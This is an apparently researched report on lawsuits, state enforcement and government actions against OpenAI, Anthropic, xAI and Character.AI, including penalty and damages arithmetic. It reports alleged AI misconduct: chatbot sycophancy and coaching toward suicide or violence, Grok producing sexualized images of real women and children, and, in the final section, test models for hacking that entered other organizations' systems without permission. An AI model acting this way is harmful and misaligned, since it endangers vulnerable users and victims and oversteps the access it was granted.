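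OpenAI can compare ChatGPT to an encyclopedia, but the families say their complaint is about the chatbot itself: its memory of past conversations, its humanlike manner, its habit of agreeing with the user (sycophancy) and its failure to end a dangerous conversation.

The families' approach has worked in an early ruling. Megan Garcia sued the chatbot company Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself in 2024. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway, of the federal court in Orlando, Florida, let most of the case go ahead. She treated the app as a product for claims about flaws in its design, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers had reasoned similarly in the federal social media cases in 2023, when she asked whether each feature of the apps, such as parental controls, resembled a physical product.

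This distinction works well for a missing age check, but less well for sycophancy, which reaches a user only through words. OpenAI can argue that a claim about sycophancy is really a claim about what ChatGPT wrote. If OpenAI wins that argument, the families can still sue for negligence, which does not require a product. They would then have to prove that OpenAI was careless, so internal messages about rushed testing would become more important.

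### Section 230 and free speech

Section 230, a US law from 1996, bars courts from treating a website as the publisher of information that someone else provided, so people generally cannot sue Facebook over another user's post. OpenAI raised it in response to the Raines' lawsuit, but the law protects a company only for content it did not help create, and ChatGPT composes its own sentences. OpenAI's best reply is that ChatGPT reworks other people's text in response to a user's prompt. At a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that the law does not protect poetry or polemics written by AI.

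Section 230 may also not cover claims about design. In 2021 the Ninth Circuit allowed parents to sue Snap over a Snapchat filter that displayed a user's speed, after three young men died in a speeding car. The parents' claim was about a feature Snap had built and did not depend on who wrote the messages.

The First Amendment's protection of speech is a more serious obstacle. In 1988 a California appeals court dismissed a suit by parents whose 19-year-old son had killed himself while listening to Ozzy Osbourne. It held that the First Amendment protected the songs and that the musician could not have foreseen the death. But unlike Osbourne's songs, which were meant for the general public, ChatGPT's answers went to one teenager who had told it what he was planning. Courts give less protection to speech that helps a particular person do a particular harm. In 2019 the highest court in Massachusetts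 upheld the manslaughter conviction of Michelle Carter, who had pressed her boyfriend by text and phone to go through with his suicide.

Conway said she was not prepared, at that early stage, to hold that a chatbot's output was speech. Other judges do not have to follow her, and she left open the possibility of ruling differently later. If a higher court ruled that the output is speech, that could weaken every claim over ChatGPT's words.

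### Proving what caused a death

Courts long treated suicide as the dead person's independent act, which broke the causal link between a careless defendant and the death. California has relaxed that rule, and a family there can win if the defendant's conduct left the person unable to resist the impulse to suicide. In general, the conduct must be a substantial factor in the harm but need not be the only cause.

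OpenAI can also argue that it had no duty to prevent a suicide. In 1988 California's supreme court ruled that pastors who had counselled a suicidal man owed him no such duty. The families can reply that the pastors had not given him instructions for suicide, and that OpenAI built and sold the chatbot.

These cases are unusual because chat logs record what the dead person read and wrote, often up to the last hours. That evidence can help either side. A jury in the Raine case could read the passages on suicide methods and also the 100 or more suggestions to seek help. It could then divide the blame, and California law would reduce the award in proportion. If a jury assessed the harm at $10 million and found OpenAI 40% at fault, OpenAI would owe $4 million.

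When a chatbot user attacks someone else, the user's crime is the direct cause of the harm, so the victim has to show that OpenAI could have foreseen it. This is why a woman suing OpenAI over a stalker alleges, according to Bloomberg Government, that the company knew he was dangerous.

### Character.AI, Google and Grok

In January 2026, before a jury heard Garcia's case, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with her and with families in Colorado, New York and Texas on undisclosed terms. Google had paid $2.7 billion in 2024 to license Character.AI's technology and hire its founders, and Conway had refused to dismiss Google from the case. The settlement gives Microsoft reason to worry, because the families were able to pursue a much richer company through its ties to a start-up.

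The settlement also meant that no appeals court reviewed Conway's decision, which favours the plaintiffs. The Bartz settlement likewise left Anthropic's win on training unreviewed on appeal. Character.AI had stopped letting under-18s hold open-ended conversations with its chatbots in November 2025. The same restriction would be expensive for any company that hopes to keep its teenage users into adulthood.

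The suits against xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, raise fewer questions about causation. xAI's chatbot, Grok, edited photographs of real women and children into sexualized images when users of the social network X asked it to in late 2025 and early 2026. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualized images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. Ashley St. Clair, a writer who has a child with Musk, sued xAI in January 2026, and other women and teenagers have brought class actions.

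In the Grok image cases, the image itself is the injury, so plaintiffs don't have to prove what a dead person was thinking. Section 230 is also a weak defense because Grok made the images. US law lets a victim of child sexual abuse imagery claim $150,000 without proving a loss, so 1,000 children could claim $150 million in total. SpaceX bought xAI, Grok's developer, in February 2026, so SpaceX shareholders now bear the risk.

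### The states sue

Florida was the first state to sue OpenAI, on 1 June 2026. The Florida Attorney General's Office's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that OpenAI advertised ChatGPT as safe and reliable while it encouraged suicides, helped mass shooters and collected data from children. The suit also cites a mass shooting at Florida State University, according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI, naming Altman personally*.

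Florida makes ten claims, including deceptive trade practices, negligence, strict liability and public nuisance (a harm to the community at large). It wants damages, civil penalties, an injunction and the surrender of profits, according to PPC Land (2026). It also wants Altman held personally liable, and says he chose which ChatGPT features went into production. The Florida Attorney General's Office disclaims any federal claims, which makes it harder for OpenAI to move the case out of the state's courts.

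Less than two weeks later, 42 attorneys general were investigating OpenAI together. Stan (*42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing*, 2026) reports that New York's subpoena demanded documents on advertising, user engagement, health data and the treatment of minors and older people. OpenAI said it was cooperating. An inquiry costs little by itself, but it can give dozens of states the documents they need to sue.

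On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits in their own courts. Bernard and Hendrix found that the suits share lawyers and long identical passages. All eight states accuse OpenAI of making false promises of safety, especially to parents. Levy (2026) reports in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* that Iowa alleges ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice and coaches people to hurt themselves or others. Arizona alleges that ChatGPT sometimes discourages teenagers from sharing personal information with their parents.

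The suits differ because state laws differ. Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, notes that Arkansas adds claims for negligence, defective design and violation of a state children's privacy law. Montana's privacy law restricts the use, without consent, of features that keep minors online longer. Iowa highlights harm to older users because it can increase the penalties there. The states want penalties, the deletion of data and orders that could halt tests of advanced models until OpenAI adds safeguards.

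OpenAI replied that ChatGPT already has protections for teenagers. According to the company's own figures, reported by Levy, nearly nine in ten teenage users use ChatGPT for learning, information or productivity, and they average less than 15 minutes a day.

Seven of those eight attorneys general are Republicans, but the next two to sue were Democrats. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, told Bloomberg News in September 2025, after the Raine suit, that he was "encouraged" by a talk with Altman (Insurance Journal, 2025). He sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* concerns OpenAI's models breaking into other organizations' computers during tests, and has little to do with children. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the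 Hugging Face hack* that Bonta wants a court to make OpenAI change how it works and to take any profits from the practices he calls risky.

Oregon sued OpenAI the next day for $2.035 billion, accusing the company of endangering children and lying to their parents. The state's Department of Justice announced the suit in *AG Rayfield Launches “Keeping Kids Safe” Initiative, Takes Action Against OpenAI* (Duncan, 2026). Attorney General Dan Rayfield said no particular incident in Oregon had led to the suit, according to OPB's *Oregon AG sues OpenAI, claims company knowingly endangers teens* (2026).

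A state that accuses a company of deceptive advertising generally has to show that the advertising was likely to mislead people, which is much easier than proving what caused a death. Section 230 does not cover a company's own advertising, and the First Amendment does not protect misleading commercial claims. The states' deception claims are therefore less likely to fail than the negligence and nuisance claims brought alongside them.

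Oregon's evidence fits this approach. The state cites tests of ChatGPT's teen protections by Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews children's media. Megaw (2026) reports in *Oregon Says ChatGPT’s Teen Safety Tools Don’t Work, Seeks Over $2 Billion* that accounts registered to adults did not reliably switch to those protections even when testers said they were 13. On 201 prompts that called for help, ChatGPT offered a crisis or medical resource 74% of the time and named a hotline 23% of the time. But it encouraged the user to talk to a trusted adult 94% of the time, which OpenAI can use in its defence. A court would have to compare these results with what OpenAI promised parents.

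### How penalties multiply

Consumer protection laws usually cap the penalty for each violation and leave judges to decide what counts as a violation. Florida allows up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, one where the company knew or should have known its conduct was unfair or deceptive. The Florida Attorney General's Office says ChatGPT has "millions" of users in the state, including tens of thousands under 13. The table uses the lowest numbers that fit those descriptions and an invented count of 50 advertisements.

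| What counts as one violation | Violations | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Each misleading advertisement | 50 | $500,000 |
| Each user under 13 | 20,000 | $200 million |
| Each user in Florida | 2 million | $20 billion |

If every user had ten conversations and each one counted, the maximum would be $200 billion. Both figures cover only Florida, which has about 7% of the US population. Extending the $20 billion count to the whole country at Florida's rate would bring it to nearly $300 billion, about a third of OpenAI's valuation.

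Oregon may have reached its $2.035 billion by similar arithmetic. The complaint does not explain the sum, but Rayfield said his office calculated it from the number of minors who use ChatGPT in the state and the penalties available, according to 中新经纬's *上市前夕，OpenAI被索赔133亿元* (2026), a Chinese business report that relays The Oregonian. Oregon's maximum penalty is $25,000 per wilful violation, so 81,400 violations would produce exactly $2.035 billion. But Megaw describes the figure as a minimum claim for damages, with penalties on top. If so, Oregon will have to show that the state or its residents lost that much.

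### Why companies rarely pay the maximum

Judges can choose any penalty below the maximum, and they consider how serious the conduct was and what the company can afford. The US Constitution also forbids excessive fines, which gives a company grounds to appeal a penalty far out of proportion to the harm.

California's case against Johnson & Johnson over surgical mesh shows how violations are counted. In 2020 a judge found 275,195 violations, mostly individual brochures and other marketing materials, and imposed $1,250 for each, half the $2,500 the law allowed, for a total of $344 million. An appeals court cut this to $302 million because the state had not shown that some of the company's conversations with doctors were deceptive. In March 2026 a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading people about children's safety on its platforms, less than a fifth of what the state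 had sought.

States have reasons to settle, as the authors in Bartz did, and a settlement can also bring safer products much sooner than a trial. The theoretical maximum still gives the states bargaining power, because a company's directors cannot be sure that a court will choose a low number.

### Meta's settlement as a yardstick

Meta's settlement shows what a large group of states can get. The Associated Press' *Meta reaches $18B settlement with states over teen social media addiction* (2026) reports that on 26 August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion and add stronger child-safety measures to Facebook and Instagram. The deal ended a trial and settled claims by nearly every state. News From The States' *Meta to pay 47 states up to $17.1B* (2026) gives a slightly lower figure, for penalties paid to 47 states, the District of Columbia and some territories.

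The larger sum is about 9% of Meta's revenue in 2025. For OpenAI, $18 billion would be about 2% of its March valuation. But OpenAI would find it harder to pay than Meta would, because Meta makes large profits and OpenAI loses money.

OpenAI has grounds to expect to pay less. Meta's platforms had attracted teenagers for over a decade, while ChatGPT came out in November 2022. If the states divided $17.1 billion by population, a state of Oregon's size would get roughly $220 million, about a ninth of what Oregon is demanding from OpenAI. But Meta was not facing claims that its product had coached people to kill themselves or others.

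A single settlement may also be harder to reach. Dozens of states sued Meta together in federal court in October 2023, and it took them nearly three years to get a deal. The states suing OpenAI have filed separately, and Zweifel-Keegan thinks they did so because they want local juries to hear the cases. OpenAI could therefore settle with some states and still lose badly in another.

The product changes may matter less to OpenAI than they did to Meta. Meta's changes include time limits for teenagers, and *Meta will pay up to $18 billion to settle states' lawsuit* (Holt, 2026) reports that Meta called on YouTube and TikTok to set them too. Such limits reduce Meta's advertising revenue, because it earns more the longer people scroll. They would cost OpenAI little if its figure of 15 minutes a day is right. Reliable age checks could cost it more, since some adults would refuse to prove their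 age and might switch to a chatbot without such checks. Like Meta, OpenAI wants its competitors to face the same rules. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told Levy that state policies should cover the whole industry, "not just one company".

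## What did Elon Musk's and Apple's suits against OpenAI threaten?

Unlike the families and states that accuse OpenAI of hurting people, Elon Musk and Apple accused it of taking what belonged to someone else. Musk said its leaders had turned a charity into a business for their own benefit, and Apple says former employees brought Apple's secrets to OpenAI. In such cases, a court may order compensation, but it may also reassign the company's shares, undo its legal structure or forbid it to use a technology. Musk lost at trial in May 2026, and Apple's case continues.

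### Musk's claims

Musk helped found OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) puts his contribution at $38 million, while The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit* puts it at about $44 million. He left in 2018. The next year OpenAI created a for-profit arm that capped its investors' returns, and Microsoft invested $1 billion. Musk started xAI in 2023 and sued OpenAI, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, in federal court in August 2024.

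Two claims reached the jury. The first was breach of charitable trust. If a donor gives money for a particular charitable purpose, whoever holds it may have to use it for that purpose alone. Musk said he had paid for a nonprofit lab that would serve humanity, and that Altman and Brockman had used his money to build a commercial one.

The second was unjust enrichment, which requires someone who has profited unfairly at another's expense to hand over the profit. Courts can measure such a claim by the defendant's gain, even if the plaintiff lost much less, so a donation of $38 million could support a demand for many billions.

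Musk added Microsoft as a defendant in November 2024, accusing it of aiding and abetting the breach of trust. Like the estate of Suzanne Adams, he was trying to hold Microsoft, a much richer company, responsible for OpenAI's decisions.

### From $38 million to $134 billion

In January 2026 Musk's lawyers filed estimates by C. Paul Wazzan, a financial economist, that OpenAI had wrongly gained $65.5 billion to $109.4 billion and Microsoft $13.3 billion to $25.1 billion, so together they owed up to $134 billion. The headline figure had grown by the time of the verdict, and Tabios (2026), in *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, called it a $150 billion lawsuit.

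Wazzan started from the $500 billion at which investors had valued OpenAI in October 2025 and credited part of that to Musk. Musk's lawyers said he had supplied about 60% of the early funding, recruited staff, made introductions and lent the project his reputation. A rough version of the sum is easy to reproduce:

Claim = OpenAI's valuation × the nonprofit's stake × the share of that stake credited to Musk

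The nonprofit's 26% stake was worth $130 billion at that valuation. Half of that is $65 billion, almost exactly the bottom of Wazzan's range for OpenAI. Reaching the top of the range requires crediting Musk with 84% of the stake or assuming that the stake was worth more.

When investors value the company more highly, only the first number in the formula changes. The table assumes that Musk gets credit for half the stake and that new share sales do not dilute it.

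| OpenAI's valuation | Claim |
|---|---|
| $500 billion (October 2025) | $65 billion |
| $852 billion (March 2026) | $111 billion |
| $1.4 trillion (OpenAI's reported target) | $182 billion |

A copyright award matters less as a company becomes more valuable, because the maximum per work is fixed, but a claim to 13% of the company grows with its value. If Musk had instead lent OpenAI $38 million at 10% interest, compounded annually, he would have been owed about $99 million after ten years, regardless of OpenAI's value.

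OpenAI and Microsoft asked the judge to keep Wazzan's analysis from the jury, calling it made up and impossible to verify. The analysis is weakest in the share it credits to Musk. No one can test whether he deserves half the nonprofit's stake or a twentieth of it, because no one can observe an OpenAI that began without him. Nearly all of OpenAI's money, and the work that produced ChatGPT, came after he left.

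Musk's lawyers compared him to an early investor in a start-up, who may make thousands of times the original stake. Early investors do take the most risk, but they negotiate for a fixed number of shares and accept that later funding rounds will dilute them. Musk donated his money and received no shares.

It was also unclear whether Musk should receive any money the court awarded. If OpenAI's leaders had robbed a charity, the victim was the charity rather than Musk. OpenAI and Microsoft objected to moving billions from a nonprofit to a donor who now ran a competitor. In April 2026 Musk asked that any award go to OpenAI's nonprofit instead of to him.

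That change would have reduced the harm to OpenAI as a whole, but not to its other investors. If the company had paid $109.4 billion to the Foundation, the Foundation would have borne about $28 billion of the cost itself as a 26% shareholder, and the other shareholders would have lost $81 billion.

### The threat to the restructuring

Musk also wanted the judge to undo OpenAI's conversion and remove Altman and Brockman from their posts. Investors might have feared this more than the damages. The October 2025 restructuring had replaced capped returns with ordinary shares in a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must also pursue a stated public purpose. People who bought those shares were paying for uncapped profits.

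Undoing the restructuring would also have disrupted OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's cloud computing, while OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of cloud computing from Microsoft. Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until 2030 or until an independent expert panel verifies that OpenAI has built artificial general intelligence, whichever comes first.

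A judge would have hesitated to undo all this, particularly after outside investors had put in billions more. In March 2025, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers had already refused to block the conversion before trial. Even so, a 5% chance of an order that cut OpenAI's March 2026 valuation by a third would have meant an expected loss of about $14 billion.

### A verdict about dates

The trial in Oakland lasted three weeks, and the nine jurors decided it in less than two hours. On 18 May 2026 they found unanimously that Musk had missed the three-year deadline for suing (Fortune, 2026). According to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026), they did not go beyond the first question on the verdict form.

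By August 2021, three years before Musk sued, OpenAI's for-profit arm and Microsoft's first investment had been public for two years. Musk argued that the limitations period should start only when he discovered the alleged wrongdoing, but no juror agreed, according to The Next Web.

The jury's role was advisory, so Gonzalez Rogers could have rejected its finding. She accepted it and dismissed the claims, saying there was "a substantial amount of evidence" to support the finding, according to Michigan Public (2026). The claim against Microsoft failed too, because it depended on the claim for breach of trust, as Local News Matters explains.

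Musk's lead lawyer, Steven Molo, told reporters that he planned to appeal and pointed out that nobody had ruled on whether OpenAI breached a charitable trust. Gonzalez Rogers suggested that an appeal would be difficult. Appeals courts seldom overturn findings of fact, and the question of when Musk should have known about OpenAI's plans is largely factual. The Daily Beast, citing The New York Times, also quotes her as calling Musk's antitrust claims, which were not part of the trial, "not very good claims".

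Semafor described the verdict as clearing the way for OpenAI to go public, and the company filed its confidential paperwork the next month. The verdict removed the plaintiff who most wanted to break up the new structure, but it did not establish that the structure was lawful. It also does not bind the two state officials who supervise OpenAI's nonprofit. California gives its attorney general ten years to sue over the misuse of charitable assets.

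### What Delaware and California can still do

OpenAI needed Delaware and California to accept its restructuring because it is a Delaware nonprofit with charitable assets in California. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). OpenAI first proposed to end the nonprofit's oversight of the business, but dropped that plan under pressure from attorneys general Kathy Jennings of Delaware and Rob Bonta of California.

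In return for their not objecting, OpenAI agreed that the nonprofit would appoint the company's directors and could remove them. On questions of safety and security, those directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The nonprofit board's safety committee can halt the release of a model even if it meets OpenAI's own risk thresholds. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the company's board but can attend its meetings.

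Shareholders therefore risk OpenAI's own safety committee stopping a product, which would affect revenue as an injunction would. The size of that risk depends on whether the nonprofit uses its power. Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. If he is right, shareholders have less reason to fear the committee and more to fear a state deciding that OpenAI has broken its promises.

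The *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with California Attorney General Rob Bonta requires OpenAI to give him 21 days' notice before the nonprofit consents to a change of control, changing the company's mission, reducing the nonprofit's special voting rights or moving either headquarters out of California. Bonta can hire experts to examine the proposal at the nonprofit's expense. Senior staff must be available to meet his office every quarter, and either side can take a dispute to a court in San Francisco.

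The memorandum does not give California an express veto, but three weeks is long enough for the state to ask a judge for an order. The list does not include selling shares to the public, so OpenAI could go ahead with an ordinary stock market listing that left the nonprofit in control. Delaware's conditions require advance notice of significant changes in governance.

California's acceptance also depended on OpenAI having supplied accurate and complete information. If the company turned out to have omitted something important, Bonta could argue that his promise not to object no longer held. He reserved his rights in other litigation, so the memorandum did not stop him from suing OpenAI in November 2026 over how it tests models. Jennings has also signaled that she is willing to sue. Not For Private Gain, a coalition that opposed OpenAI's original plan, quotes her as saying "we are not shy to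 go into the courtroom".

### Apple's suit over hardware

Apple and OpenAI have been partners since 2024, when Apple agreed to build ChatGPT into its software. On 10 July 2026 Apple sued OpenAI in San Jose over its plans to make devices. The other defendants are io Products, the hardware business OpenAI bought in 2025, and two former Apple employees. PPC Land (2026) identifies them as Chang Liu, an electrical engineer who left Apple in January 2026, and Tang Yew Tan, who spent 24 years at Apple and is now OpenAI's chief hardware officer.

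Apple alleges a "coordinated pattern of misconduct at an institutional level" (Huamani and O'Brien, 2026, *Apple files lawsuit accusing ChatGPT maker OpenAI of stealing trade secrets*). It says OpenAI extracted confidential details of product design, manufacturing, testing and suppliers from former Apple employees. The accusations range from stealing laptops to using recruitment as espionage (Forlini, 2026, *Stolen laptops, data breaches, secret moles, and recruiting-as-espionage*).

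A trade secret is information that its owner has taken reasonable steps to protect and that is valuable because competitors do not know it. Under the federal law Apple is suing under, the owner can recover its losses and the other side's gains. If the theft was wilful and malicious, a court can award up to twice that amount in extra damages. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler notes that Apple wants these extra damages, its legal fees, and preliminary and permanent injunctions.

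Mark Lemley, a law professor quoted in Stanford Law School's *Apple sues OpenAI, two former employees for trade secrets theft* (2026), thought Apple's suit could become "a very big case". He considered it weak on OpenAI's hiring of hundreds of people from Apple, which he said was legal because California allows employees to leave for a competitor. He thought the case was stronger if those employees took confidential documents and OpenAI is using them.

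OpenAI denies the allegations and says it has no need for Apple's secrets. In August it asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that Apple had not shown it owned a protectable secret or plausibly alleged that anyone misused one, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Seeks Dismissal of Apple's Trade Secrets Lawsuit* (2026). A similar defence had worked against xAI in June, when Judge Rita Lin dismissed its trade-secret suit because xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced an engineer to take anything, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026) reported. Apple's claim against OpenAI is more direct, because it accuses a current OpenAI executive of taking part.

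Early signs have favoured Apple. Claims Journal's *Apple-OpenAI Judge Says He's 'Likely' to Side With iPhone Maker* (2026) reports that on 14 October Judge Edward Davila said he was "highly likely" to bar the former employees from using Apple's information at OpenAI, but balked at letting Apple inspect every device and database that might hold its secrets. According to Levytam (2026), in *OpenAI Agrees Not to Use Allegedly Stolen Apple Trade Secrets [Report]*, OpenAI agreed the same day not to use the disputed information while the case continues and to copy the contents of 14 employees' devices as evidence.

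On 27 November OpenAI countersued, accusing Apple of stealing OpenAI's trade secrets through an employee who returned to Apple, and of pressuring suppliers not to work with OpenAI. Apple called the countersuit an attempt to distract from its own suit, in which, Apple says, the court has already ordered OpenAI to stop using Apple's confidential information (Tsai, 2026, *OpenAI Countersues Apple*). The trial is set for July 2027 (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Countersues Apple, Accusing It of Stealing Trade Secrets*).

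### Could Apple delay the listing?

Bloomberg reporters Mark Gurman, Annelise Levy and Georgia Fearn wrote in the October article carried by Claims Journal that the dispute had "put a cloud over the startup" as it prepared to go public. They did not predict a delay, and there is little reason to expect one. A company can list with a serious lawsuit pending if it tells investors about the suit, as Anthropic did with its music cases. OpenAI had also decided against listing in 2026 for reasons that went well beyond the Apple dispute.

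The direct cost of a late product would be small. Bloomberg has reported that OpenAI's first device will be a smart speaker costing more than $300. If OpenAI sold 10 million a year at $300 each and kept a fifth of the revenue as profit, it would earn $600 million a year. Losing a year of that profit would cost OpenAI about 0.07% of its March valuation. Even writing off io, which OpenAI agreed to buy for about $6.5 billion in shares, would cost less than 1%.

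Apple could do more damage if investors are counting on devices to make OpenAI less dependent on other companies' phones. A court order that only bars OpenAI from using particular documents would leave those plans largely intact, but one covering a finished design could force engineers to start again. OpenAI's allegation about suppliers also suggests that manufacturers could delay the speaker for fear of losing Apple's business, even if OpenAI wins in court.

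## How can governments cut a lab's sales or stop a model?

A government can act against a lab within hours, much faster than a court. Apple's case against OpenAI will not reach trial until July 2027, and the plaintiffs in Bartz waited more than a year before Anthropic paid anything. In February 2026, by contrast, US agencies began dropping Anthropic's models on the day President Donald Trump told them to. In June, an export order led Anthropic to switch off its two strongest models for almost three weeks. Both times, the arguments over the restrictions came after they had taken effect.

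### The Pentagon's blacklist

US intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree or be labeled a supply-chain risk, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). He also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act, a law for compelling essential suppliers, to obtain Claude without the restrictions.

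Anthropic refused, and on the afternoon of 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic. The federal personnel office blocked Claude the same day, and the Treasury had removed it by the end of the following week. The formal letter labelling Anthropic a supply-chain risk did not arrive until 4 March.

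Hegseth relied on two procurement laws. The first, section 3252 of the US military code, lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from its national security systems if an adversary might sabotage or spy on them. The second, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, can apply more broadly, potentially to all federal contracts. Lawfare, a website about national security law, found only one earlier public use of these powers, in September 2025. The government can use either law without a judge's prior approval.

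On 9 March, Anthropic sued over the first law in San Francisco and over the second in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, and the two courts issued opposite rulings.

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin blocked the measures on 26 March, 27 days after Trump's announcement. On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticizing it in public, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that section 3252 did not let Hegseth forbid contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic. The Pentagon could still choose another supplier.

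On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other label while the case continued. The judges accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm, as Metz reports in *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*. But they called this a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. They were also unwilling to manage the military's choice of AI suppliers during a conflict.

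On 25 September a panel of the same court upheld the label by two votes to one. The majority rejected the claim of retaliation and thought the Pentagon had acted reasonably after Anthropic refused to lift its restrictions, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down unexpectedly and cause military operations to fail.

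Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. As of 20 November, the court had not decided. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expected the court to agree because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

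Together, the two rulings let the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own supply chain but not impose the wider ban. Protection from the wider ban may not last, because the government appealed Lin's March order to the Ninth Circuit, where both sides had agreed to wait for the D.C. Circuit's decision.

### What the blacklist could cost

The Pentagon's $200 million of business, spread over two years, was only about 0.15% a year of Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue of $67 billion. Other customers' reactions mattered more. Over a hundred businesses contacted Anthropic with doubts about working with it. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to a competitor's model for its non-military work with the Food and Drug Administration.

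Hegseth's order to contractors was potentially the most damaging part because it could have cut Anthropic off from data centres it runs on, which are harder for a lab to replace than a lost customer. Amazon and Google own large stakes in Anthropic and supply much of its computing power, and both also sell cloud computing to the Pentagon. Taken literally, the order would have made them choose between Anthropic and the military.

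The Justice Department took a much narrower position in court. It said the section 3252 label did not stop military contractors from using Claude for other work, according to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. A contractor could even use Claude to write software for a national security system, as long as Anthropic was not a formal subcontractor. But a cautious company might have dropped Claude because of Hegseth's post, weeks before government lawyers said it didn't have to.

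Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cost it 50% to 100% of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients, and reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". The government offered no evidence against this estimate. According to a Reuters report carried by Defense News, Anthropic says the designation has already cost it billions. The court record supports only the estimate of future losses, which depends on the government being allowed to reinstate the full ban.

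If Anthropic lost $3 billion of sales in a year, its revenue would be 4.5% below the annualized third-quarter level. If it could not reduce its costs, its operating profit would fall by about 40%, based on that quarter's margin.

Government lawyers pointed out that Anthropic's valuation had risen since the ban. Lin replied that the company had been operating under her injunction, so the increase was little evidence of what would happen without it. Investors may have been betting that the courts would protect Anthropic, or thought the lost sales were too small to matter.

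### The June export order

On 12 June 2026 the Trump administration barred all foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order applied both inside and outside the United States, including to Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026). Anthropic said it could comply only by disabling both models for every customer. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June after reviewing its national security concerns, Miller (2026) reports in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Anthropic began restoring access the next day.

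The Commerce Department's power over commercial exports comes mainly from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Its rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export, so an export order can affect an office in San Francisco. The Act also exempts the department's decisions from the usual court review of agency actions. A company can still argue that an order violates the Constitution, but negotiating is usually quicker. Anthropic got its models back in less than three weeks by working with the government, but waited more than six months for the D.C. Circuit to rule on the Pentagon's label.

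In April 2025 the US government tightened export controls by requiring Nvidia to get a licence to sell its H20 chip to China. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge that quarter for chips and materials it could no longer use.

The June order's cost to Anthropic depends on how many customers switched to an older version of Claude. At the third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in about $183 million a day, so losing all its sales for 19 days would cost $3.5 billion. If the two models brought in a third of revenue and nobody switched to an older one, the loss would be about $1.2 billion. The real figure is probably lower, because some customers must have switched and Anthropic was probably earning less in June. Even so, the order could plausibly have cost Anthropic hundreds of millions of dollars in under three weeks, while the company has two years to pay the $1.5 billion Bartz settlement.

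A short interruption could also have lasting effects. Businesses that built products on Fable 5 lost the model without warning, and now have a good reason to keep a contract with a second lab. If the government regularly held up new models for 19 days, that would be roughly like delaying all of a lab's cash flow by 19 days, which would reduce the value of the hypothetical $1 trillion lab by about $5 billion.

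### The hacking incidents and the Federal Trade Commission

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models they were testing for hacking ability had reached the public internet and entered other organizations' systems without permission. Yicai's *两家美国人工智能公司面临欧盟正式调查* (2026), a Chinese business report, reports that these incidents triggered the European inquiry into both companies. California has sued OpenAI over similar events, and US federal regulators are also investigating.

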